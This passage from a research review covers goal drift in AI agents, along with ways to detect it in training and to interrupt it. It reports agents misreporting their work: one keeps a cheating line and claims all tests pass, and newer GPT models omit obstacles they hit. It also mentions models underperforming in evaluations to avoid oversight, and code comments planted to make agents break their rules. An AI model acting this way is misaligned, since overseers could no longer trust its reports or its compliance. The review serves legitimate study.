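Here φ is the share of the available money that the agent put into stocks suited to its assigned goal, in the baseline (b) and in the test run (e). If the share was 80% in the baseline and 60% in the test, the score is 0.2. *Drift through inaction* measures what the agent fails to sell:

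$$GD_{\text{inaction}} = \max(0,\ \psi_e - \psi_b)$$

where ψ is the share of the final portfolio still in stocks that suited the temporary goal.

Suppose an agent puts all its new money into low-emission stocks but keeps most of its old ones, so that 60% of its portfolio is still in profitable polluters, compared with 5% in the baseline. It scores 0.55 for inaction and zero for actions. The action score doesn't reflect the failure to sell because money tied up in unsold stocks doesn't count as available.

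The four models in the study date from 2024 and are long out of date. When the system prompt only stated the goal, all of them drifted from it in response to the messages. Their action scores, where higher means more drift, ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the assigned goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. With profit as the goal, the stronger models drifted more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored above 0.9, while the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini scored between 0.5 and 0.6. A more emphatic prompt, which told the agent to pursue only its assigned goal and ignore the other, nearly eliminated the drift.

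The emphatic prompt was not enough to prevent drift when the agent first had to pursue a temporary goal of making a profit. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of profit-seeking, even without hostile messages. Claude 3.5 Haiku bought the right stocks but sold fewer of the old ones the longer the temporary phase lasted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted through its purchases in 240 runs, some of which began with more than 90,000 tokens of profit-seeking. It drifted only slightly through inaction, and only in the hardest setting.

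At the end of the runs that combined a temporary goal with hostile messages, Arike and colleagues asked each agent to state its goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named the wrong one, but GPT-4o mini did in a large majority of runs. So besides being slow to sell, GPT-4o mini usually described a goal that its instructions had told it to drop.

### Taking over from an agent that drifted

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the simulation with models from 2025. When the goal was profit and the prompt was emphatic, every newer model had close to zero drift over 30 quarters of hostile messages, while GPT-4o mini still drifted. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) also found that recent models resist single attempts to divert them from their goal.

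The newer models did worse when they took over another agent's run. Menon and colleagues gave a newer model the full history of a 30-quarter run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted from its goal, then had it manage the fund for ten more quarters. In two other tests, GPT-4o mini pursued low emissions as a temporary goal for 16 or 32 quarters, then traded for another ten before the newer model took over.

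Menon and colleagues scored the fund's investments each quarter on a scale from 0, entirely in line with the assigned goal, to 1, entirely in line with the rival goal, with 0.5 for an even split. Each score reflected only the investments at that time, so an agent could recover fully from a bad start. The table shows which models did so consistently.

| Model | After 30 quarters of pressure | After a 16-quarter temporary goal | After a 32-quarter temporary goal |
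|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5-mini | Yes | No | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | No | Yes | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | No | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | No | No | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No | No | No |
| Qwen3-235B | No | No | No |

After the temporary goals, most of the models that failed had correctly identified what they should do. They invested new money in profitable stocks but didn't sell the environmental ones that GPT-4o mini had left them. Arike and colleagues had measured this same weakness as drift through inaction.

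In the first column, every model continued the same GPT-4o mini run. All ten repeats of the test used that same history, so we can't tell from the results how often a drifting history has this effect. The effect also depends on the task. In a simulated emergency room, GPT-4o mini was assigned to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, but in its history it drifted toward treating the sickest first. Most of the newer models soon returned to the assigned order. Only Qwen3-235B stayed noticeably off course after the pressure test, and only Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to recover fully after a temporary goal. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue is less likely to cause confusion than managing a fund with many tools.

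Inherited histories affect an agent's working habits as well as its goals. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) switched models partway through linked series of shopping, travel and search tasks. When the larger model Qwen3.5-27B took over shopping tasks from the smaller Qwen3.5-4B, it mentioned the budget and checked its work much less than usual, almost as little as the smaller model did. Strong models generally did worse after inheriting a weak model's history, and weak models did better after inheriting a strong one's. The pattern persisted when Choi and colleagues compared only runs with the same earlier successes and failures, so past mistakes can't fully explain it. *The Handoff Tax* (2026) reports that for coding agents too, the value of an inherited history depends on the direction of the switch.

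Summarising an agent's history can remove good habits as well as bad ones. When Choi and colleagues summarised the smaller Qwen model's history before passing it to the larger model, the larger model's average score on the remaining tasks rose from 23.7% to 29.9%. When they summarised the larger model's history for the smaller one, the smaller model's score fell from 28.6% to 14.7%.

The closest test on models from late 2026 is in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026). Models took over sessions in which a weaker model had done something wrong, such as cheating on a coding test, and had to find the problem, repair it and tell the team. Five leading models passed 81% of these tests on average, compared with 97% when they did the same tasks from the start. Gemini 4 Argon passed 98% and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 64%.

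Most of the failures were in coding, where the leading models failed 56 of 165 takeovers. In 44 of those, the cheat was still in the final code. In one case, an earlier model had satisfied a faulty test by adding a line that returned a wrong answer. Claude Opus 5.5 described the test as a typo but kept the line and reported that all the tests passed, much as the fund managers knew their goal but kept the wrong stocks.

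This is only a partial replication, because the new model inherits a bad shortcut rather than a competing goal. Some failures also happened because the model didn't notice what had changed. When Wu and colleagues showed it a list of the earlier model's edits, it left altered test files in place in 1 of 18 runs, compared with 17 of 18 without the list. But it still left wrong answers that had been written into the code to pass a test in 16 of 24 runs, compared with 22 of 24 without the list.

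Another of their tests is closer to a case of one subgoal crowding out the others. A senior teammate becomes absorbed in a minor problem as the main deadline approaches, and the model has to bring the team back to its goal in time. The five leading models passed this test between 67% and 94% of the time. Wu and colleagues scored each model only on tasks it could do alone, so lack of ability is an unlikely explanation for the failures.

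### Warnings in the code

An agent can also encounter a rival goal in the material it works on. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a rule that favoured one value over another, then planted code comments containing arguments for breaking the rule. They tested three pairs of values, with the rule favouring each value in turn.

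| Values | Rule favouring the first value | Rule favouring the second value |
|---|---|---|
| Utility and privacy | Send raw user records for analysis | Anonymise all user records |
| Convenience and security | Write test passwords into the code | Keep passwords out of the code |
| Efficiency and security | Rely on an earlier login check | Check the login again before sensitive operations |

Each experiment had ten runs per model, and each run had 12 programming requests in random order. Most of these rules took almost no extra work to follow, unlike the reviewers' requirements that coding agents often broke while repairing bugs. For privacy, the agent only had to set one option to true or false.

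The comments ranged from a colleague's tip to a notice about external auditors and large fines. When the rule favoured efficiency and the comments argued for security, GPT-5 mini broke the rule increasingly often, and in every run by the ninth request. When the rule required raw user records and the comments argued for privacy, the same model went from never breaking the rule to breaking it almost constantly. Claude Haiku 4.5 also abandoned the rules that favoured utility and convenience, though it seldom broke the one that favoured efficiency. Both models mostly kept to rules that protected privacy or security when the comments argued against them.

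Saebo and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to values that the models acquired in training. That explanation is reasonable, but part of the asymmetry could also come from a difference in the strength of the arguments used in each direction. A warning about privacy can invoke the law in a way that a plea for more accurate data usually can't. A careful employee who found a legal notice contradicting their instructions might also stop and ask. The study excluded refusals from the scores, so its figures can't show how often a model chose that option.

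Grok Code Fast 1 showed the opposite pattern. It broke few rules that opposed privacy or security, but it often sent out personal data when comments said that the analysis needed it. A second language model, checking for deliberate violations, confirmed this. So training doesn't always make privacy harder to dislodge than the value opposing it. Even where it does, anyone able to edit the code could make an agent disobey its instructions by writing a false security warning.

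Runs without planted comments help separate the effect of the comments from the effect of run length. GPT-5 mini and Haiku followed most rules throughout these runs, so a dozen requests weren't usually enough to cause drift. The exception was the rule about writing passwords into the code, which GPT-5 mini and Grok broke increasingly often without any pressure. The checking model found no sign that they had planned these violations, so they may have been mistakes.

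### From balance to one number

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2026) tested whether language models can balance two objectives when no message argues for either. It used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, both from 2024, and ran each task ten times for 100 steps. At every step, the model saw the full history and replied only with numbers.

In one task, the model had to keep two independent quantities near a target of 100 while random changes pushed them up and down. It could add to either quantity but not subtract, so when a quantity was too high, the right move was to wait. It received a small reward for every unit it added, and a penalty of ten points per unit once a quantity was more than 10 from its target. The model saw the rewards and penalties separately, never as a total.

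Both models could usually manage a single quantity. With two, they often began well but then drove one far above its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both close to 100 for about 40 steps, then let the second climb to more than 200 above its target. In another, it began increasing the amount it added to the second quantity, five units at a time. By step 99 it was adding 325, and the quantity was 10,984 above target. For that step, the formula gives a reward of 325 and a penalty of about 110,000.

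The second task had diminishing returns. The model could harvest ten units per step and divide them between two goods, with existing totals of 110 and 120. The reward depended on the logarithm of each total, so another unit was worth more for the good the model had less of, and a separate penalty discouraged imbalance. The table applies the reward formula, without the imbalance penalty, to three runs and to an even balance.

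| Run | Final total of A | Final total of B | Reward from harvesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even balance | 615 | 615 | 337.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, told to balance | 659 | 571 | 336.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, not told | 1,076 | 154 | 254.3 |
| GPT-4o mini, told to balance | 125 | 1,105 | 236.0 |

In the run without the hint, Claude 3.5 Haiku split its first ten units three to seven, but by step 11 it was putting everything into A. On the last step, its ten units earned 0.9 points when they would have earned 6.3 on B, which is a clear case of crowding out. Telling the models to balance the goods improved their performance but didn't prevent every failure.

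Pihlakas and Kuriakose report no overall failure rate, so it's unclear how often runs failed, though some went well to the end. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a post about the same experiments, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta explain that averages hide the problem, since a run that maximises one objective and a run that maximises another look balanced when averaged together. Counting the failed runs would have avoided this.

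### What causes the drift?

Imitation is the best-supported explanation for drift. Language models continue patterns in their context, which includes their own earlier actions. Arike and colleagues tested this by replacing the agent's output during the temporary phase with random strings. Drift scores rose with the number of random strings in the context. But an agent that copies random strings can't use its trading tools, which also counts as drift, so the test shows that agents copied their context but doesn't show that they adopted a goal from it. Most of the correlations between drift scores in this test and drift in the original experiment also weren't statistically significant.

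Having one model continue another's run gives more direct evidence. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued Claude 3.5 Sonnet's run than when it continued its own. Sonnet started buying the wrong stocks when it continued GPT-4o mini's run. These differences were also mostly too small to be statistically reliable, but Menon, Choi and their colleagues found similar effects in newer models.

In the BioBlue logs, the model also seems to imitate its own earlier actions. In the GPT-4o mini run with the balancing hint, it harvested 5 of each good, then 4 and 6, then 3 and 7, and so on until it reached 0 and 10, where it stayed. An agent trying to maximise one good could have gone straight to 10. An experimenter could test for imitation by hiding the history and showing the model only the current totals. Pihlakas and Kuriakose also suggest that training on weighted sums of rewards might teach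 models to favour extreme solutions, but no experiment has compared models trained with different ways of combining rewards.

A long context alone doesn't seem to cause drift. Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token, and nearly all the drift scores were much lower. *MemeEconomy* (2026), a simulation in which agents can choose harmful content for profit, found no clear rise in harmful choices from one round to the next. Agents seemed to settle on a policy at the start. The evidence against a gradual rise is weak, though, because the typical slope was below 0.02 per round, and a slope of 0.02 would add 40 percentage points over 20 rounds.

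An easier subgoal can also distract an agent at a single decision. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied six models that choose from a list of actions in a simulated household. In some tasks, the agent had to clean, heat or cool an object before putting it somewhere. For example, it had to heat a mug and then put it on a table. The researchers collected 116 situations in which the agent was holding the object at the destination but hadn't yet prepared it. One model, JEV, assigned a probability of 63.8% to putting the object down and 14.6% to actions that would prepare it. When the goal no longer mentioned the destination, the probability of putting the object down fell to 2.5%, and the probability of preparing it rose to 77.6%. All six models shifted in the same direction.

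JEV could evidently heat a mug, but the chance to finish the easier part diverted it. Reminding the models to consider dependencies between the requirements changed their success rates by −2.8 to +5.2 percentage points. Adding a worked example helped some models more, though one got worse. Three of the six models were general language models with reasoning switched off, and the others were specialised for quick decisions, so an agent that reasons before acting might do better.

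Forgetting the instructions isn't a good general explanation for drift. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) found that models under repeated pressure could still restate the constraints in a brief while their proposals broke them. The measured rate depended heavily on the model and on which other model judged the proposals. In the trading simulation, by contrast, GPT-4o mini often named the wrong goal. Asking an agent to state its goal can therefore reveal some kinds of drift and miss others.

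Some apparent drift comes from unclear instructions. In Menon and colleagues' takeover test, GPT-5-mini followed its goal consistently only after the prompt stated that the budget included stocks the fund already held. The same change made little difference to most of the other models. How readily a model put the system prompt above a user's request didn't predict how well it resisted drift. Qwen3-235B usually obeyed the system prompt when a user contradicted it, but often continued GPT-4o mini's drift.

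The experiments may also exaggerate the problem. They usually set two opposed goals, whereas real agents face many partly compatible ones. BioBlue's models had to answer with bare numbers after reading a long list of their own earlier numbers, which encourages them to continue the sequence. Reasoning helped in some of Menon and colleagues' tests. When they changed the goal in the system prompt after 15 quarters without announcing it, the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing the old goal, while the version that reasoned first usually switched to the new one.

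## How can drift toward one subtask be detected and interrupted?

An agent's habits during a run come largely from its training, so the training log is the earliest place to look for neglect.

### Signals during training

Suppose a language model trains on three tasks in equal shares and makes four attempts at each prompt. For simplicity, all prompts within a task are equally hard. The last two columns describe the model after 500 updates.

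| Task | Success at start | Success after 500 updates | Prompts where all four attempts fail | Prompts where all four succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 60% | 95% | 0% | 81% |
| Code | 40% | 60% | 3% | 13% |
| Logic | 10% | 5% | 81% | 0% |
| Average | 37% | 53% | 28% | 31% |

The success rate on logic halves, but the average still rises by 16 points because gains on the other two tasks outweigh the loss. The run therefore appears to be going well, and the average can keep rising long after logic has stalled.

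Tracking reward per task is the obvious remedy, but the result depends on which attempts the log includes. Some training programs discard zero-gradient prompts. If they do this before computing success rates, every remaining logic prompt has at least one success. The logged success rate for logic then falls only from 29% at the start to 27% after 500 updates, and the collapse is almost hidden.

Even a complete log is noisy for a task that the model rarely solves. With 100 attempts at logic per update, chance alone typically moves a 5% success rate by about two points. Confirming a fall from 5% to 4% takes about 3,500 independent attempts before the fall and as many after it. If the curve is flat, the task may be beyond the model, or other tasks may be slowing progress on it. An experimenter can distinguish the two by training a copy of the model on that task alone, as Qu and colleagues did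 with hard mathematics problems in *POPE*. This takes an extra training run for each task.

The worst-task score is the lowest success rate of any task. Here it falls from 10% to 5%, which shows a problem that the average hides. But it reflects only one task. Code could drop from 60% to 6% without changing it, and a task that is harder than the rest can have the lowest score throughout training. Success rates would be easier to compare across tasks if each were measured against what the model reaches when it trains on that task alone.

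Gradients can explain why a task has stalled, but they are harder to interpret. In the two-context bandit that Schaul and colleagues studied, the length of a task's gradient depends on J(1 − J), where J is the success rate. This is 0.0475 at both 5% and 95%, so a short gradient can mean that a task is nearly finished or has barely begun. Long gradients didn't reliably mark the tasks with the most to gain in the experiments on gradient imbalance.

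Comparing the directions of two tasks' gradients shows whether updates for one are likely to harm the other, but only while both gradients are nonzero. If the model starts failing every logic prompt, the reward gradient for logic is zero, so the log shows no conflict when logic most needs attention. Noise also hides conflicts. If two gradients have a true cosine of −0.5, and the noise in each estimate has nine times the squared length of the signal, the measured cosine will be only about −0.05. Averaging over more prompts helps, but each stored task gradient takes as much memory as another copy of the network's parameters.

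The share of zero-gradient prompts is easy to record and directly measures how much of a task's data is wasted. It has to be split into prompts where every attempt succeeds and prompts where every attempt fails. In the example, arithmetic and logic both have a share of 81%, although the model nearly always solves one and nearly always fails the other. The success rate can't replace this measure. If the model always solves half of a task's prompts and never solves the other half, the success rate is 50%, but none of the prompts yields a gradient.

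Additional rewards make the count of zero-gradient prompts less reliable. For example, a length reward can give a gradient to a prompt whose attempts are all wrong, so that prompt counts as useful. Counting separately for each reward avoids this. If the reward leaves out a goal, neither the count nor the gradients help, so someone has to test that goal separately.

### From actions to subgoals

The easiest check during a run is to read the agent's own account of what it did, but this works only if the account mentions the problems. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI found that in two alignment tests its new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers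 the behaviour in a section called "Blocker Deception".

An unintentional omission can still mislead a supervisor. If an agent spends most of its budget looking for a missing file and then delivers a polished report on the remaining work, the reader can't tell that one subtask blocked the others. The record of the agent's actions is better evidence than the report, but someone has to work out which subgoal each action served.

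*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divided 305 tasks into 2,814 subgoals, just over nine per task on average, for agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. For every step of a recorded run, annotators marked which subgoal the agent was targeting and whether that subgoal was feasible. For feasible subgoals, they also marked whether the step made progress and whether it completed the subgoal. Each task took an annotator 5 to 20 hours.

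Such work is too slow for routine monitoring, so the researchers tested language models as judges. The table uses Cohen's kappa to show how well two people agreed, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The other columns use macro-F1, which averages performance on the "yes" and "no" cases, so a judge can't score well by always giving the more common answer. The judge is GPT-5.6-Sol at its highest reasoning setting.

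| Label | Agreement between people | Human score | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 0.987 | 98.4% | 97.0% |
| Feasible | 0.847 | 91.6% | 61.9% |
| Progressed | 0.869 | 94.1% | 74.7% |
| Completed | 0.940 | 97.6% | 94.3% |

The judge is almost as good as a person at identifying what the agent is working on and whether it has finished. It is much worse at telling whether the agent is making progress or could succeed. It marked subgoals as infeasible in 5.1% of cases, compared with 15.3% for the annotators, and more reasoning made its judgments more optimistic. A monitor built on this judge would therefore often encourage an agent to keep working on an impossible subgoal.

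Some of this is real ambiguity. For example, a menu option may seem not to exist until the agent opens the right submenu, and a code change may add both a feature and a bug. The judge also reads the whole run in one request, at a total cost of about 82 cents per task. It can therefore use later steps to interpret earlier ones, which a monitor can't do during the run.

The labels make it possible to count how long agents persist with different subgoals.

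| Model | Steps per completed subgoal | Steps per feasible subgoal left incomplete | Steps per infeasible subgoal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 4.9 | 8.2 | 17.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.2 | 10.5 | 9.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.9 | 28.7 | 39.8 |
| Minimax M3 | 21.2 | 64.3 | 80.7 |

Claude Sonnet 5 spent about four times as many steps on an infeasible subgoal as on one it completed, whereas Claude Opus 5 usually gave up quickly. In one run, however, Opus 5 spent 59 steps on irrelevant actions. It still completed all the subgoals, so checking only the final result would have missed them.

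These figures don't measure how agents choose between competing subgoals, because Wang and colleagues kept only tasks whose subgoals have to be done in order. An agent stuck on the third subgoal usually can't switch to the fourth. But the labels would work just as well for independent subtasks.

### How concentrated is too concentrated?

Once each action has a subtask, a program can measure how unevenly the agent has divided its effort. Suppose five subtasks, A to E, receive 80, 5, 5, 5 and 5 of an agent's 100 actions. The usual concentration index adds up the squares of the shares:

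$$H = 0.8^2 + 4 \times 0.05^2 = 0.65$$

Squaring each subtask's share of the effort and adding the squares measures how concentrated the effort is. Economists use the same sum to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. It is 1 if one subtask gets everything and 0.2 if five subtasks get equal shares. Dividing 1 by the sum gives the number of subtasks that, with equal shares, would produce the same concentration. Here that number is about 1.5, although the agent worked on all five subtasks.

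The index doesn't distinguish neglect from a sensible priority, and it is 0.65 in both of the following cases. In the first, the last 20 actions on A added 1 point, and each of the four other subtasks still has 85 points available. Moving those actions to the other subtasks would have given up 1 point for a chance at some of the 340 available there. In the second, the last 20 actions on A added 30 points, and each of the other subtasks has only 4 points left. Moving those actions would have given up 30 points to gain at most 16.

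A useful alarm therefore has to measure how much recent actions have achieved and estimate what the other subtasks could still yield. Recent progress is one of the labels the language-model judge got wrong most often. Even an accurate label can mislead, because some subtasks yield nothing until the agent has put in a minimum amount of effort. Twenty actions without visible progress are a reason to reconsider, but they don't prove that continuing would be a waste of effort.

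The index also depends on the period it covers and on whether effort is counted in steps or tokens. An agent that finishes five subtasks one after another, with 20 actions each, has an index of 0.2 for the whole run but 1 within each block of 20, so a monitor that uses only recent actions would raise an alarm about orderly work. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Kimi K3 wrote about 3,000 tokens per step and Claude Opus 5 about 300, partly because an agent can pack several actions into one step. If an agent does this on only some subtasks, each subtask's share of steps will differ from its share of tokens.

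An agent's recent progress can't show how well it would do on a subtask it hasn't started. In the contest where an agent spent all ten actions on one programming problem, whether it should have switched depended on what it could have done on the other five problems, and judging that requires measuring its ability separately.

### Separating effort from ability

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, developed such a measurement. They define goal-directedness as how far a model uses the resources and abilities it has to achieve a given goal. Their test measures a model's ability at each part of a task separately, predicts how well it would do on the whole task if it used those abilities fully, and compares the prediction with its actual score:

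$$GD = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{actual}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{predicted}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}$$

R is the total reward, and the random score comes from choosing actions at random. A model scores 1 if it does as well as its abilities allow, even if its total reward is low.

In one of the tasks, the model is given several simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and has to build the tallest tower it can from two of them. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading has a typical error of 10% of the block's height. For an 8-centimetre block, one reading is typically off by 0.8 centimetres, and the average of 16 readings is typically off by 0.2 centimetres.

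To estimate ability, Everitt and colleagues first asked each model to report the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated the tower task 10,000 times. In each simulation, they added errors drawn from that record to the true heights, chose the two blocks that seemed tallest, and recorded the tower's true height. If the simulated towers average 18 centimetres, random ones 15, and the model's own 16.5, the model's goal-directedness is 0.5.

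The simulated builder has to choose from noisy estimates, as the model does. This avoids a weakness of the oracle gaps in the shared-budget contests, where the reference allocation could benefit from lucky runs.

Every model took fewer measurements per block when the estimate was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, noted that it should probably measure again, and went ahead with a poor result anyway. The researchers found that the longer context didn't explain the decline. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their abilities fully. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its score, but left it well below the prediction.

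The eight models in the test date from early 2025 or before, and none of them used extended reasoning, so the scores are weak evidence about current agents. The method is still useful. On one task that involved both planning and building, GPT-4o did no better than other models, even though it built almost perfectly when that was its only job. In a benchmark that recorded only the final score, this result would have looked like a lack of ability.

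The prediction from the separate tests assumes that the model knows how the parts fit together and tries at least as hard on a short test as on a long task. If the model holds back on the short test, the prediction will be too low and the model's goal-directedness will look too high. *OSWorld-Pro* and similar benchmarks can't rule this out either. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that researchers have found models underperforming in evaluations, arguably to avoid modification or oversight.

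A low score also doesn't show where the missing effort went. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to give short answers and finish quickly, which conflicts with measuring a block 16 times. To detect crowding out, an evaluator would have to compute the ratio for each subtask of a longer job. A low ratio on subtask B and a high one on subtask A, with most of the logged actions spent on A, would be much stronger evidence than a concentration index alone.

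### An agent that watches another agent

These measurements need many runs, and they come too late to help an agent that is wasting its budget. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, from October 2026, describes a second agent that follows the first one's work and can interrupt it. The paper's definition of goal drift includes cases where a temporary subgoal comes to dominate the overall goal. In one example, a search agent finds the actress it needs with its first search, then uses three more searches on the same film instead of working on the rest of the question.

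The steering agent is a language model, Qwen3-8B, that reads the question and the full list of actions each time the list grows. It begins with a fast judgement. The prompt asks whether the next action will strongly influence the final outcome, and the program reads the probabilities that the model gives to "yes" and "no":

$$v = \frac{p(\text{yes})}{p(\text{yes}) + p(\text{no})}$$

The higher this priority is compared with a threshold, the more likely the program is to start a full intervention. With a priority of 0.8, it starts one 80% of the time if the threshold is 0.5, but only 31% of the time if the threshold is 0.9. Operators can therefore change how often the agent intervenes by adjusting the threshold, without retraining the agent.

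In a full intervention, the same model reasons about what is going wrong and writes a note of one to three sentences, which might name a search to run. The working agent sees the note only while choosing its next action. A fast judgement takes about 0.3 seconds, while an intervention takes about 30 seconds because the model writes about 1,800 tokens.

Both abilities come from the same training experiment. The program takes a moment from an earlier run and has the steering agent write four different notes. The working agent then continues from that moment twice with each note and twice without one. The reward is the word overlap between the final answer and the correct one, or zero if the agent broke the required format. Only the steering agent is trained on the results.

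For the notes, training uses GRPO, with the average result without a note added to the group of four. For the fast judgement, the program calculates how much the notes changed the result at each moment, and trains the model to rank moments from the same task in that order. The measure of change is

$$q = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{j=1}^{4} \lvert \bar R_j - b \rvert$$

where R̄ⱼ is the average reward after note *j* and *b* is the average without a note.

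The bars in this formula, which remove the sign, have an awkward consequence. The following two moments show it.

| | Result without a note | Results with four notes | Average change | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First moment | 0.4 | 0.8, 0.5, 0.3, 0.3 | +0.075 | 0.175 |
| Second moment | 0.8 | 0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | −0.6 | 0.6 |

Every note at the second moment does harm, but the fast judgement learns to rank that moment higher because a note there makes more difference. GRPO gives the least harmful note a positive advantage of 0.56, since its reward of 0.5 is above the group's average of 0.32. This may matter less as the notes improve and more of the changes they cause are gains.

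Chance also raises the measured priority. Suppose the working agent is completely right half the time and completely wrong the other half, regardless of what the notes contain. With two continuations for each option, *q* still averages 0.375. The fast judgement may therefore learn to pick out moments when the outcome is uncertain. The outcome is often uncertain when an agent is drifting, but also when it is working well on a hard question.

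### What steering achieved

The researchers tested the steering agent on seven question-answering benchmarks. Without help, the working agent, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, averaged 42.70 on a measure of word overlap with the correct answer. An untrained steering agent raised this score by 1.84 points, and a trained one raised it by 6.66 points, intervening an average of 0.93 times per task. The researchers also trained the same supervising model in the same way for two other roles, planning the work in advance and checking the answer at the end.

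| Kind of supervision | Gain, untrained | Gain, trained | Turns per task, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan in advance | +1.0 | +3.2 | 8.8 |
| Check the answer | −1.1 | +2.2 | 6.8 |
| Steer during the run | +1.8 | +6.7 | 6.2 |

Without supervision, the agent took 6.4 turns, so steering helped most and was the only one of the three that didn't make runs longer. The 0.93 interventions and the fast judgements also add about 30 seconds per task.

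The trained steering agent also raised the scores of agents it had not seen in training, by 15.78 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 12.01 for Mistral-7B and 5.92 for Phi-4. On two harder benchmarks that require searching the open web, average accuracy rose from 26.5% to 36.3% and from 16.8% to 23.8%, while on a third it stayed at 49.5%.

It's less clear how much of the improvement came from correcting drift. The researchers scored answers and didn't measure whether the working agent spent less effort on exhausted subgoals. When the steering agent intervened most often, the gain grew to 17.11 points, more than one would expect from an occasional reminder. The steering agent may have been doing part of the work itself, since it was newer and stronger than the agent it supervised, had practised on similar questions, and was instructed to suggest exact searches. Comparing its advice with notes that contain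 only "this subgoal is finished, return to the question" would help separate the two effects.

Interrupting a team of agents was harder. The researchers used a team with a planner, two searchers, a verifier and a writer, in which the verifier could repeatedly reject good answers. The steering agent could attach a note to a message or send it back. When an untrained steering agent intervened at every handover, the team's score fell by 7.14 points and its turns rose from 9.2 to 24.1 per task. After training, the steering agent raised the score by 5.34 points when it intervened at every opportunity. Most of that gain came from questions that combine several facts. On two of the three benchmarks of simpler questions, the team scored about three points lower than without steering.

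All these tasks are searches for short answers that a program can check. Training requires restarting a run ten times from each intermediate point it evaluates, which is practical when a run is six searches long. It would take far more computation for a day-long programming task, and would be impossible where an action, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

### False alarms in coding agents

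Coding agents have received similar help, with less effect on the final result. In *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling*, Yang, Liu and Sun (2026) describe ToolPulse, a monitor that looks for several kinds of unproductive behaviour. Its most common alarm was for what they call strategic fixation. ToolPulse warns the agent of this when three successive stretches of recent steps look alike in features such as the tools used, the length of their output and whether they produced errors.

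A language-model judge considered 700 of 1,841 such alarms (38%) invalid. This isn't surprising, since none of the features measures progress. A programmer who edits, tests and edits again produces a repetitive record whether the bug is nearly fixed or not. A simpler test for excessive exploration, which flagged searches with unusually long output or running times, did worse. The judge confirmed only 799 of the 3,191 flagged searches (25%) as excessive. The researchers had expected this problem and used the test only on finished runs, so that it couldn't interrupt legitimate work.

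After 62% of the valid fixation alarms, the agent changed its approach in a way that addressed the problem. Across all kinds of alarm, agents responded usefully to 67.8% of valid reminders when these were brief and only described the behaviour, compared with 56.1% when a second model wrote specific advice. Runs with that advice also had far more fixation alarms (1,124 compared with 236), and in one run the alarm went off at 30 steps in a row.

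The changes in behaviour hardly affected how many bugs the agents fixed. They fixed 101 of 270 without help, and between 99 and 105 with each of the four kinds of help. An agent that stops repeating itself still has to find the bug. The researchers assessed responses to alarms only in runs with help, so some of the agents that changed course might have done so without a reminder. The researchers could test this by having the monitor record alarms silently in half of the runs and counting how often those agents move on by themselves.

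## Can training keep every task improving?

If a task falls behind in training, a developer can give it a larger weight, which multiplies its part of each update, or sample it more often, which puts more of its prompts in each batch. Doubling the weight has the same average effect on the update as doubling the number of prompts, but in practice the two can work very differently, especially when many prompts yield no gradient.

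If a batch contains ten logic prompts, each with a 5% chance of yielding a gradient, then 60% of batches provide no gradient for the logic task, and giving the task a larger weight has no effect in those batches. In most of the other batches, only one prompt yields a gradient, so a larger weight amplifies an update based on that prompt alone. With 60 logic prompts per batch, only 5% of batches provide no gradient for the task.

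*Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling* (Corrado, Huang and Hanna, 2026) compared sampling hard tasks more often with giving them larger weights. It used four navigation tasks in a small grid, each with a longer route to the goal than the last. The hardest task needed four times as much data as the easiest for an equally accurate gradient. Agents that sampled the hard tasks more often learned fastest. Agents that sampled all four equally but gave the hard ones larger weights learned more slowly than agents with neither adjustment. The smaller weights on the easy tasks slowed learning on them, so the agents had less skill to carry over to the hard ones.

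In GRPO, some prompts yield no gradient, so a task's share of the sampled prompts can differ from its share of the useful ones. Suppose a designer wants half of the useful prompts to be puzzles and a quarter to come from each of two other tasks. If 80% of puzzle prompts yield no gradient, compared with 20% for the other tasks, then sampling puzzles half of the time makes them only 20% of the useful prompts. To make them half, the designer has to sample puzzles 80% of the time.

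### From a limit on gaps to a set of weights
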